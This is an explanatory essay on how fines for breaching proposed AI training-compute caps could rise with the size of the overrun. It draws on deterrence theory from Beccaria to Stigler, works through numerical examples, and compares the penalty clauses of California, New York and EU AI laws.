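# Marginal deterrence and graduated penalties for breaches of AI compute thresholds

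## Compute caps and the reason penalties should rise with the breach

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computing power a developer may use to train an AI model. A developer can exceed the cap by a little or a lot, so lawmakers have to decide the penalty for each size of breach. Marginal deterrence is the principle that a worse violation should carry a heavier penalty. Otherwise, someone who has already decided to break a rule has no reason to break it only slightly. Eighteenth-century writers on criminal law worked out the principle for thefts and assaults, and economists restated it around 1970 as a condition on how fast penalties must rise. Caps on training compute exist so far only in proposals, so lawmakers would have to design the penalties without a record of past fines to consult.

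### What a cap counts

Training an AI model means running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one such operation. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros.

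FLOP measthe total number of operations, but the unit is easy to confuse with a measure of speed because chip makers advertise their products in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled rather than its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that rate. To reach 10^26 FLOP, a developer would need roughly 10,000 A100s running at full speed for a year.

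Regulators count the arithmetic operations used to train a model because researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, the amount of error in its predictions. Loss falls as compute, data and parameters increase together. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. More people will also come to rely on it, so any failure will do more harm.

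Compute is also a practical quantity to regulate. A developer can estimate it before training starts, but cannot test a model's capabilities until the model exists. An outside party, such as the company renting out the chips, can check the figure without learning how the model works. And because compute costs money, a high limit does not affect universities and small firms, which cannot afford to reach it.

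The link between compute and risk is still loose. Loss falls fairly smoothly as compute grows, but the ability to do particular tasks sometimes arrives in jumps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Early versions could do almost no arithmetic, but performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Better algorithms loosen the link further. The same article cites research estimating that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, so a cap fixed in FLOP would allow stronger models each year. Heim and Koessler add that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

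Heim and Koessler therefore conclude that compute should serve as a first filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny, and that it should generally not determine on its own which precautions a developer must take. They accept precautionary measures tied to compute if regulators can lift them once they prove unnecessary. A cap relies on compute more heavily than a filter does, since a model trained above the cap is unlawful even if it would have turned out harmless. No penalty schedule can fix that, but the loose link between compute and danger does bear on how heavily to punish breaches of different sizes. A model trained with 10% more compute than the cap allows may be no more dangerous than one trained just within it, while a model trained with ten times the compute is much more likely to be more dangerous.

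Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a developer that exceeds a cap by 10% is roughly 25 days ahead of it. One that uses twice the cap is roughly six months ahead, and one that uses ten times the cap is roughly 20 months ahead.

### Thresholds that trigger duties and caps that forbid

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute at which a legal rule begins to apply. The requirements that then apply vary considerably between laws. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may still train the model, and may train larger ones later.

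American law has followed the same pattern at a higher threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reporting at 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it. California's SB 53 applies at 10^26 FLOP and places heavier duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. The California State Assembly's analysis describes it as a light-touch law built on transparency. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. Even SB 1047, the more demanding California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, did not set a cap. According to the Assembly's analysis, that bill "does not ban the creation and use of AI" above a compute threshold.

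A compute cap is a threshold that a developer may not exceed. For example, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, proposed in December 2026, would limit the computing resources available to developers (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

A compute cap changes what counts as a breach. A developer that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in California and meets its transparency duties has committed no breach. If it fails to file a report, it has committed an offence, but one with no natural size in FLOP. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the same training run is itself the breach, and its size is exact. The overrun, which is the training compute used above the cap, is 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

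Incentives near the threshold also differ between a law that triggers duties and a cap. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, some observers worry that SB 53 creates a regulatory cliff and that companies will stay just below 10^26 FLOP to avoid its duties. Staying just below a cap is compliance, which is what the legislator wants. The drafter of a cap has to worry about the developer that has decided to exceed it and must still choose how far to go.

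### From the sheep-stealer to the economists

The proverb "one might as well be hanged for a sheep as a lamb" describes that choice. World Wide Words' *Hanged for a Sheep as a Lamb* traces it to a time when English law punished many crimes, including sheep-stealing, with death. A thief who faced hanging either way did better to take the full-grown animal. The earliest known version appears in John Ray's *English Proverbs* of 1678. A newspaper list reproduced in Bodleian Libraries' *Executions in Oxford* (2016) includes John Grace, John Cox and Richard Cox, who were hanged on 27 March 1786 for stealing sheep.

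By then the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria had used the thief's reasoning to criticize the law. In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), he proposed ranking crimes by the harm they do to society and matching them with a scale of punishments. He argued that if two crimes of unequal harm carry the same punishment, nothing deters people from committing the more harmful one when it benefits them more. He doubted that the scale could be mathematically exact, but he thought it was enough for the legislator to mark the main divisions and keep them in order.

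The English utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham broke the idea into separate rules in *The Utilitarian Theory of Punishment*, a selection from his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). The first is that punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence, because otherwise people will commit the offence anyway and the punishment achieves nothing. If this fails to stop someone who is choosing between two offences, the punishment for the greater must be "sufficient to induce a man to prefer the less". If he has already settled on a particular offence, the punishment should give him a motive to hold back from every additional part of the harm.

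The rule about two competing offences fits a kidnapper deciding whether to kill the victim. A compute overrun is closer to a single offence that the offender can enlarge by degrees, since each further FLOP is more of the same act. Bentham's reasoning therefore calls for a penalty that keeps rising through the whole range of possible overruns. A heavier penalty for "serious" breaches would leave long stretches in which going further does not increase the penalty. But Bentham also thought that provisions that add more confusion than deterrence should be left out of the code, because people cannot respond to distinctions they cannot follow.

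According to the economics dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), economists then largely ignored the subject until 1968, when Gary Becker published *Crime and Punishment*. Becker analyses offending as a choice made by comparing costs and benefits. The relevant cost is the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability that the authorities impose it. A one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine has an expected cost of $100, as does a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10,000 fine.

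These two threats are equally strong to a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average outcome, but they don't cost the state the same amount. Convicting one offender in ten takes more police, judges and juries than convicting one in a hundred, while a large fine costs little more to collect than a small one. Becker showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to let the chance of conviction fall close to zero and raise the penalty to compensate. He thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished the few offenders they caught so severely.

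Becker qualified the result. The crime figures he had suggested that offenders tend to like risk, in which case a near-zero chance of capture is no longer best. He also acknowledged that juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme. He held that more damaging crimes warrant both a greater chance of conviction and a heavier punishment because they do more harm to others. He noted in passing that offenders switch between crimes, but it was the reply to his article that brought back into economics the principle that a thief needs a reason to steal the lamb rather than the sheep.

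George Stigler gave that reply in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), where he asked why society should not impose the heaviest penalty for every offense if heavy penalties cost so little to impose. Becker had answered by counting the offender's gain as a benefit to society, to be weighed against the harm. Stigler found this implausible and asked what evidence there was that society places any positive value on a murderer's satisfaction. He based the limit on the offender's choices instead, writing that "marginal costs are necessary to marginal deterrence." If minor assault and murder are both punished by execution, someone who commits the assault faces no further penalty for murder. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000.

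A footnote in his article makes the point in Becker's own notation. An offender's expected utility is

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where Y is the gain from the crime, f the fine, p the probability of conviction, and U the value that the offender attaches to a given amount of money. Now hold p and f constant and let Y grow. Both terms increase, so the larger crime is always the better choice. This is true however high the fine is. A very large fine may persuade the offender to commit no crime at all, but if it fails to do so it has no further influence on the size of the crime. Only a fine or a chance of conviction that grows with Y can supply that.

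Stigler then stated how fast the growth must be. In this second formula he used p for the opposite probability, that of getting away with the crime. With S for the number of crimes, Q for the size of each and F for the punishment, the condition at every size Q is

d(pSQ)/dQ ≤ d[(1 − p)SF]/dQ.

The left side is the rise in the offender's expected gain as the crime becomes slightly larger, and the right side is the rise in the expected penalty. The expected penalty must rise at least as fast as the gain at every step. A state can raise it by imposing larger fines or by pursuing larger crimes harder, and Stigler expected a sensible state to do both.

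Polinsky and Shavell give the modern version with the example of a factory that can release a small or a large amount of pollutant into a river. They also give another reason for graduated fines, which applies when one enforcement effort uncovers violations of every size, as a tax audit does and an inspection of training records might. The authority then cannot save money by setting a different chance of detection for each offence, so the best fine is the harm divided by the common chance of detection. This fine rises with the harm until it reaches the maximum available.

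They also warn in their entry that, to make penalties rise steeply enough, a legislator may have to set the penalty for small violations so low that it no longer deters them. More developers would then exceed the cap, though each by less. This risk is greatest where the law limits the top penalty, because penalties can then rise steeply only if they start low.

Marginal deterrence assumes that offenders calculate, and Bentham's critics doubted that people acting from passion do. He replied that everyone calculates to some degree, and most carefully when money is at stake. Whether or not this is true of every offender, it fits a company planning a training run, which must reserve chips and approve a budget long before the run starts. The company already has to budget for the size of the run, so it can include a penalty that varies with size in the same calculation.

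### The running example

Suppose a law caps training compute at 10^26 FLOP per model, and that much compute costs about $100 million. A developer is considering a training run at 1.1, 2 or 10 times the cap. The table shows what it would gain from each, compared with stopping at the cap. The case is hypothetical and all the amounts are assumed, including the price of compute, which is the same per FLOP at any scale.

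| Size of the run | Overrun | Cost of the extra compute | Assumed gain after paying that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the cap | 10^25 FLOP | $10 million | $30 million |
| 2 times the cap | 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | $200 million |
| 10 times the cap | 9 × 10^26 FLOP | $900 million | $1,000 million |

The extra compute in even the smallest breach equals the total at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The assumed returns diminish as the breach grows. Each dollar of extra compute brings a net gain of $3 in the smallest breach, $2 in the middle one and about $1.11 in the largest. But the total gain keeps rising. Going from 1.1 to 2 times the cap adds $170 million, and going from 2 to 10 times adds another $800 million, so without a penalty the developer would choose the largest run.

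The developer is risk-neutral and, unless stated otherwise, has a one-half chance of having to pay a penalty, whatever the size of the overrun. A fine of $100 million therefore has an expected cost of $50 million. The analysis also assumes that the developer keeps the trained model and the whole gain from it even if it has to pay the fine, whereas in Stigler's formula a thief who fails gains nothing.

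## Testing whether a fine gives a reason to stop at a small breach

A drafter needs two tests to compare a proposed fine with what the developer would gain from exceeding the compute cap. The compliance test compares the expected penalty for a breach with the whole gain from it, and shows whether the developer would do better to stay within the cap. The incremental test compares the rise in the expected penalty with the rise in the gain as the breach grows, and shows whether a developer that is going to exceed the cap would do better to exceed it only slightly. A fine can pass either test and fail the other.

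### The two tests

Let x be the overrun, g(x) the developer's gain from it after paying for the extra compute, p(x) the chance that the developer has to pay a penalty, and F(x) the fine. Compared with stopping at the cap, a developer that overruns by x can expect to be better off by

g(x) − p(x)F(x).

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, use the same comparison for a single offence: a risk-neutral person commits it only if the gain exceeds the expected fine. A fine therefore passes the compliance test at size x if

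p(x)F(x) > g(x).

If this holds at every size, every overrun loses money on average, so a developer with these gains stays at the cap whether or not the penalty rises with the breach. For example, a fine of $2,100 million for any overrun, however small, has an expected cost of $1,050 million if the developer has a one-half chance of paying it. That is more than even the largest run in the running example would bring in.

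The incremental test matters for a developer that will breach the cap anyway. It may have an unusually valuable contract that it cannot fulfil within the cap, or it may have gone over by accident. For any two overruns a and b, where b is the larger, the test is

p(b)F(b) − p(a)F(a) > g(b) − g(a).

If the penalty rises by more than the gain between every pair of run sizes, making the run larger always leaves the developer worse off, so it has a reason to choose the smallest breach that serves its purpose. For very small increases in size, this is Stigler's condition, except that he also allowed the penalty and the gain to rise at the same rate, which would leave the developer indifferent between the sizes.

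A schedule can pass the incremental test between breaches and still make a small breach worthwhile. Suppose the fines for the three runs in the example are $40 million, $400 million and $2,100 million. Going from 1.1 to 2 times the cap adds $180 million to the expected penalty and $170 million to the gain. Going from 2 to 10 times adds $850 million to the penalty and $800 million to the gain. The developer therefore has no reason to enlarge a small breach. But the small breach brings in $30 million for an expected penalty of $20 million, so the developer will train with 10% more compute than the law allows. To prevent this, the schedule must also pass the test for the step from no breach to the smallest one.

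Both tests compare the penalty with the developer's gain. A regulator could set a fine based on harm, as Polinsky and Shavell recommend, without knowing that gain, but a developer whose gain exceeded the harm would pay the fine and go ahead. The drafter of a cap has to base the fine on the gain, because a cap is meant to stop the run whatever the developer would pay, and nobody can yet say how much harm another 10^25 FLOP does.

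### A flat fine of $100 million

Suppose the law sets a fine of $100 million for any breach, and the developer has a one-half chance of paying it. The expected penalty is then $50 million, whatever the size of the breach. With a one-half chance of paying, the fine must be twice the gain to cancel it, and the last column of the table gives that fine for each size.

| Size of the run | Assumed gain | Expected penalty | Net result for the developer | Fine that just cancels the gain |
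|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the cap | $30 million | $50 million | −$20 million | $60 million |
| 2 times the cap | $200 million | $50 million | +$150 million | $400 million |
| 10 times the cap | $1,000 million | $50 million | +$950 million | $2,000 million |

The fine passes the compliance test only for the smallest breach. It fails the incremental test throughout, because the expected penalty stays at $50 million while the gain rises. The developer will therefore train at ten times the cap, as it would have done with no fine. Large overruns may be easier to detect, but even if the regulator were certain to find the largest one, the developer would pay a flat fine of $100 million and gain $1,000 million.

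To deter all three breaches, the fines must exceed the amounts in the last column. Those amounts rise by $60 million for the first 10^25 FLOP of overrun, then by about $38 million per 10^25 FLOP up to twice the cap, and by $20 million per 10^25 FLOP from there to ten times the cap. The rate of increase falls because the example assumes that each further unit of compute brings in less money than the one before, and the schedule is wrong if that assumption is wrong.

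### Diminishing returns to compute

Scaling laws support the assumption. Under these power laws, multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts the avoidable part of a model's loss by the same percentage. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a developer would need roughly 90 times the training compute to halve the error rate. At that rate, a run at 1.1 times the cap would reduce errors by about 1.5% compared with a run at the cap, a run at twice the cap by 10%, and a run at ten times the cap by 30%. The largest overrun uses 90 times as much extra compute as the smallest but reduces errors by only about 20 times as much.

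Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that these returns shrink so much that even companies able to scale up exponentially faster than others will eventually have little advantage. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which the same three researchers wrote with others, qualifies this claim. Large and small developers converge on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored out of 100, as both approach the top, but the gap may persist or widen on a measure without one. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so a better model is worth little to her once models are nearly always right. The other wants to hand over ever longer tasks and will keep paying for improvement.

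The returns to compute also look modest when measured in working time. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks, most of them with the help of one of 13 language models. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute was associated with tasks taking about 6% less time. On the fitted curve, 10% more compute would save about 0.25% of the time, and twice the compute would save just under 2%.

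The estimate is imprecise, with a p-value of about 0.31. If compute had no effect, roughly three experiments in ten would still produce a result at least this large. When the models worked alone, their grades rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale for each tenfold increase in compute, but grades did not improve with compute when people used the models. The participants had only a text chatbot with few tools, so the experiment may understate what a larger model is worth to a customer who lets it work unsupervised.

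If revenue followed such a curve, an extra FLOP would bring in a tenth as much at ten times the cap as at the cap. Its price would be the same, so at some size the next FLOP would cost more than it brought in, and the developer would stop there even without a penalty. The running example assumes that the developer has not reached that size even at ten times the cap, so the penalties in the example have to keep rising.

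### When the gain jumps

Small improvements in a model's accuracy at each step can greatly increase the length of the tasks it can complete. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that completes each step correctly with probability q and cannot correct its mistakes. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is about ln(s)/ln(q). At a 50% success rate, a model that is 99% accurate at each step can complete about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can complete about 693.

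This does not by itself make the gain from compute accelerate. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the task, but if halving it takes 90 times the compute, a run with ten times the compute lengthens the task by only about 43%. Sinha and colleagues' experiments were more favourable to scale. They had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, with no sign of diminishing returns. But they tested at most four model sizes from any one family and chose not to fit a scaling law.

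The gain can still jump if customers pay only for models that meet a minimum standard. Suppose a customer has a 90-step job and will pay only for a model that finishes it more often than not. If a model trained at the cap can manage 69 steps, its developer earns nothing from this customer. If the developer trains at ten times the cap, the model can manage about 98 steps and the developer earns the full price.

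A lead over competitors can have the same effect. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and had fallen to about 4% of its starting level after a year. Newer models from rival companies took four-fifths of the lost share. Buyers on OpenRouter can switch models easily, so the decline is probably slower among large firms that have built a model into their systems. But because the marketplace was growing fast, the typical leading model still on sale after a year brought in about as much money as before.

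These figures suggest that an overrun is worth most when it puts a model ahead of its rivals, and that a cap makes such a lead more valuable because rivals that obey the cap cannot respond by training a larger model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a similar problem for two states that agree to pause AI development. A state benefits from advancing in secret if it gains a decisive lead before the other can respond. Both states keep adding chips during the pause, so the time the follower would need to catch up with the leader falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months two years later. The numbers are assumptions for a scenario, but the mechanism would also apply to a company, whose reward for a breach can grow while the cap stays the same.

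Suppose the developer in the running example gains an extra $500 million from passing its rivals, which it does at twice the cap. Its gains from breaches at 1.1, 2 and 10 times the cap become $30 million, $700 million and $1,500 million. Between 1.1 and 2 times the cap, the expected penalty now has to rise by more than $670 million, almost four times the $170 million needed before. From 2 to 10 times the cap, the required rise is still $800 million. A fine of $440 million for the breach at twice the cap, which was enough before, would now leave the developer a profit of $480 million.

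No smooth schedule can pass the incremental test between sizes just below and just above the jump, because the gain rises by $500 million while the penalty barely changes. The schedule can still work if going all the way from 1.1 to 2 times the cap loses money, since the developer then has no reason to choose the larger size. Such a schedule is hard to draft because the jump comes at a different size for each developer and shifts whenever a rival releases a model.

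### How better algorithms change the gain

Developers within the cap can also catch up by using compute more efficiently. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute required for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the cap stays fixed and the improvements reach everyone, then at a factor of 3 a compliant rival would match a run at 1.1 times the cap after about a month, a run at twice the cap after less than eight months, and a run at ten times the cap after about 25 months. At a factor of 60, it would match them after about eight days, two months and seven months respectively.

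A cap might slow this progress by limiting the experiments that researchers can run. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements in training methods used in two openly documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have remained possible even if regulators had limited researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Barnett counted only experiments reported in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing at scale. But researchers short of compute would probably have found ways to use less.

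*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) is less reassuring for compliant developers. It finds that the largest efficiency gains come from methods that work best at large scale, so limits on compute may substantially slow progress. Both findings can be true, because a method may take little compute to discover but help only in a very large run. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a lasting limit on compute could cause capabilities to stagnate, or it could lead researchers to methods that make better use of small runs.

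If researchers learn to do more with small runs, compliant rivals catch up quickly, so a developer gains less from exceeding the cap, and the penalty can rise more gently with the size of the breach. If the best methods need scale, a developer that breaks the cap gets both the extra compute and the methods that depend on it, so the penalty has to rise more steeply.

Any dollar figure for the gain therefore depends on uncertain estimates of how much better the model will be, what customers will pay for the improvement, and how soon rivals will catch up. The estimates of algorithmic progress alone differ by a factor of 20. If the true gains were three times those in the running example, the fines needed to cancel them would also triple, to $180 million, $1.2 billion and $6 billion.

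### The case for one very large fine

Lawmakers might try to avoid these estimates by setting one fine so large that no breach would be profitable. Becker's argument that a heavy fine can replace costly detection supports this approach. In the running example, a flat fine of $2,100 million deters every breach when the chance of detection is one-half. A fine of $10,500 million would do the same if that chance were one in ten.

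*Marginal deterrence at work* (Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo, 2019) uses a model of law enforcement by Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png to explain when graduated penalties are best. If every offender gains equally from breaking the law, the best policy is to permit everything up to a chosen level and impose the maximum penalty on anything beyond it. For training compute, that would be a cap with one very large fine. But if some developers gain more than others and the regulator cannot tell which ones, no single level suits them all, and the best penalties rise with the severity of the breach.

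Crinò and colleagues tested the model on the sentences of 8,071 prison inmates in the United States. Sentences were longer in states with a higher maximum punishment and cheaper policing, as the model predicts. They used income inequality as a proxy for how much people's gains from crime differ, and the pattern was stronger where inequality was higher. The results are evidence about how lawmakers and courts set penalties, but they don't show that offenders chose lesser crimes as a result.

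Some AI developers may have reasons to breach the cap that no feasible fine can outweigh. Suppose one has a contract worth an extra $2,000 million that it can fulfil only by exceeding the cap, and a 10% overrun is enough. The table compares a flat fine of $2,100 million with graduated fines of $80 million, $440 million and $2,100 million, which pass both tests for the original gains.

| Size of the run | Gain including the contract | Net result under the flat fine | Net result under the graduated fines |
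|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the cap | $2,030 million | $980 million | $1,990 million |
| 2 times the cap | $2,200 million | $1,150 million | $1,980 million |
| 10 times the cap | $3,000 million | $1,950 million | $1,950 million |

Neither schedule makes this developer comply. It does best at ten times the cap under the flat fine and at 1.1 times the cap under the graduated fines. Both schedules have the same top fine, and a developer with the original gains would comply under either.

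However, a graduated fine can fail to deter a small breach that a flat fine would prevent. A developer that gains $100 million from a 10% overrun would comply under the flat fine but breach the cap under the graduated one, because the expected penalty for that overrun is only $40 million. Graduation also doesn't help if the drafter has underestimated how much more the developer gains from a larger run. If all the original gains were tripled, the developer would choose ten times the cap under both schedules.

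Mistakes by the regulator also weaken a large flat fine. Stigler observed that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because obeying the law no longer protects people from punishment. Suppose a developer that complies has a one-in-ten chance of being fined anyway. Under the flat fine of $2,100 million, complying has an expected cost of $210 million. Training at ten times the cap has an expected loss of $50 million, so the developer does better to break the law. Under the graduated fines, if the regulator mistakenly finds a 10% overrun, complying costs $8 million on average and the least costly breach costs $10 million, so the developer does slightly better to comply.

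A developer that exceeds the cap by 10% because it miscounted faces the same flat fine as one that deliberately trains at ten times the cap. If it discovers the error during training, it can gain another $970 million by continuing to ten times the cap, with no increase in the fine. Under the graduated fines, continuing would add $1,010 million to the expected penalty, so it would do better to stop.

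A fine of $2,100 million may also be more than the law allows or the developer can pay. If the ceiling were $500 million, a flat fine at that level would have an expected cost of $250 million, which would deter the two smaller breaches but leave an expected profit of $750 million on the largest.

Economists disagree about how low the penalty for a small breach should be. Polinsky and Shavell consider offenders who can choose between a lesser and a greater harm when the fine for the greater one is already at its maximum. They argue that if the expected fine for the lesser act equals the harm it does, reducing that fine slightly is worthwhile. Some offenders switch from the greater harm to the lesser, which benefits society. Others who would have obeyed the law now commit the lesser act, but society loses almost nothing because their gain is about equal to the harm. Mookherjee and Png (1994),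 in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, go further and conclude that some very minor acts should be legal. For a compute cap, this would mean tolerating overruns up to some small margin.

Polinsky and Shavell count the offender's gain as a benefit to society, which Stigler refused to do. A legislature that gives no weight to a developer's profit from breaking the cap has less reason to punish small breaches lightly. Friedman and Sjostrom (1993) find in *Hanged for a Sheep* that the possibility of a more serious crime usually lowers the best penalty for a lesser one but can also raise it.

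Equal fines can be best even when offenders can choose among several acts. Shavell (1989), in *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, shows that this happens when the authorities can direct enforcement at each act separately. They can then raise the chance of punishment for the more harmful act without raising the fine. A compute regulator would have less freedom to do this if the same inspections uncovered overruns of every size.

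## Checking the penalties in present laws and bills

The closest models for a compute cap's penalty clause are in laws that require AI developers to publish safety documents and report incidents. The maximum fines in these laws depend on the developer's revenue, its earlier violations or the number of days a violation lasts. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have tied the fine to training compute.

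### Transparency laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, "in an amount dependent upon the severity of the violation". The penalty applies only to developers above both the law's compute threshold and its $500 million revenue threshold. These developers can incur it by failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement about risk, failing to report a safety incident, or departing from their own published safety frameworks. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty.

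Developers with less revenue have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause does not cover them. If a legislature used the clause unchanged to enforce a cap, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and few sales could exceed the cap by any amount without being fined.

SB 53's closest equivalent to a cap is its rule about frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework to stop training at a certain amount of compute, training beyond that amount would be a violation. But each developer decides what to promise and can change the promise later.

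According to the bill analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The amendments also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, so the penalty applied to fewer companies.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lowers these amounts to $1 million and $3 million. As in California, the amount depends on severity, the grounds are the same four, and the clause covers only developers with revenue above $500 million.

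The New York law also contains a daily penalty. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies its owners and contacts. If it fails to file or to correct false information, it owes $1,000 for each day of delay, plus any unpaid share of the regulator's costs. A year's delay would cost $365,000 in penalties.

Neither state defines severity. This may not matter much for a missing document, since a court can ask how important the document was and whether the developer hid something. For an overrun, severity could mean the number of FLOP above the cap, the abilities of the resulting model, the harm the model did or the developer's dishonesty about the overrun. A court might treat a concealed 10% overrun as more severe than a twofold overrun that the developer reported at once.

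### A share of turnover in the European Union

Since August 2026, Article 101 of the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke its duties under the Act, supplied misleading information, refused access to the model for an evaluation, or ignored a request to restrict or withdraw the model.

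The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets the fine, and it must keep the fine proportionate. These criteria are more specific than "severity", but the Act attaches no amounts to them.

The maximum fine rises with a provider's turnover. For the same infringement, a provider with a turnover of $20 billion faces a fine of up to $600 million, while one with a turnover of $2 billion faces up to $60 million. A provider with almost no turnover faces at most €15 million, even if it has raised enough money to spend $1 billion on a single training run.

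Turnover is also a poor guide to what a fast-growing company can gain. The Act uses turnover in the preceding financial year, so a company that has just grown from $5 billion to $20 billion faces a maximum fine of $150 million until the next year's figures count. Any link between turnover and the gain from an overrun is indirect. Large companies may have more customers for a better model, but a small company trying to overtake its rivals may have more to gain from breaking a cap.

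### SB 1047 and the cost of compute

SB 1047 would have based its fines on the cost of the model. The law firm Benesch reported that the bill as introduced allowed fines of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. The text that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), kept the percentages but applied them to the cost of the compute used to train the model, at average cloud prices at the time of training.

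This made the penalty easier to calculate. Under the earlier version, the attorney general would have had to go through the developer's accounts and decide which data and equipment purchases counted toward the cost of developing the model. The later version required only the number of operations and a market price for computing power. A developer that owned its chips and ran them cheaply would have faced the same maximum penalty as one that rented them.

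The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, the same figures as the cap in the running example. The highest fine for a first violation therefore started at just over $10 million and rose with the size of the model.

But SB 1047 allowed large training runs. It required developers to protect a model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a safety protocol. It also prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Compute affected only the size of the fine for breaking these rules. The maximum fine for the same failure to secure a model would have been about $10 million for a model at the threshold and $100 million for one ten times as large. If a legislature used the clause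 to enforce a cap, compute would determine both whether the developer had broken the law and how much it could be fined.

The legislature also limited the percentage penalty to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk to public safety. This condition would undermine a compute cap, because a cap is meant to stop a model before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. If one overrun in ten met the condition, and the developer then had a 50% chance of having to pay, the overall chance of a penalty would be 5%, and a $100 million fine would have an expected cost of $5 million.

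The condition could make the expected penalty rise faster with model size, because larger models are more likely to do serious harm, so the chance of a fine would grow along with its amount. But the developer would still owe no more than 10% of its compute cost for a first violation. A drafter who wanted to use the clause to enforce a cap would have to remove the condition or declare every overrun an imminent risk to the public.

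Besides the percentage penalty, the bill would have let the attorney general seek damages, punitive damages and injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. An injunction would not have required harm, so a court could have ordered a developer to stop before its model hurt anyone. Damages would have grown with the harm, so a developer whose model caused a disaster might have owed far more than 10% of its compute cost.

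The bill also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers that used enough compute to train a covered model and to assess what those customers intended to do. The fine was up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. In the running example, a developer that trains at ten times the cap spends $900 million on the extra compute, so a cloud provider that skipped these checks to keep such a customer would have risked very little compared with that spending.

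### Proposals from 2026

Several newer proposals carry heavier penalties. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has proposed fines that are based on a developer's revenue and increase for repeat violations.

A daily fine can rise with the size of an overrun if larger runs take longer. Suppose the developer in the running example has enough chips to reach the cap in 100 days, and the law counts each day of training above the cap. The developer would train unlawfully for 10 days to reach 1.1 times the cap, 100 days to reach twice the cap and 900 days to reach ten times the cap. At $2 million a day, the fines would be $20 million, $200 million and $1,800 million. With a one-half chance of paying, the expected penalties would be $10 million, $100 million and $900 million,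 compared with gains of $30 million, $200 million and $1,000 million. The largest breach would still be profitable, but far less so than under any of the clauses in force.

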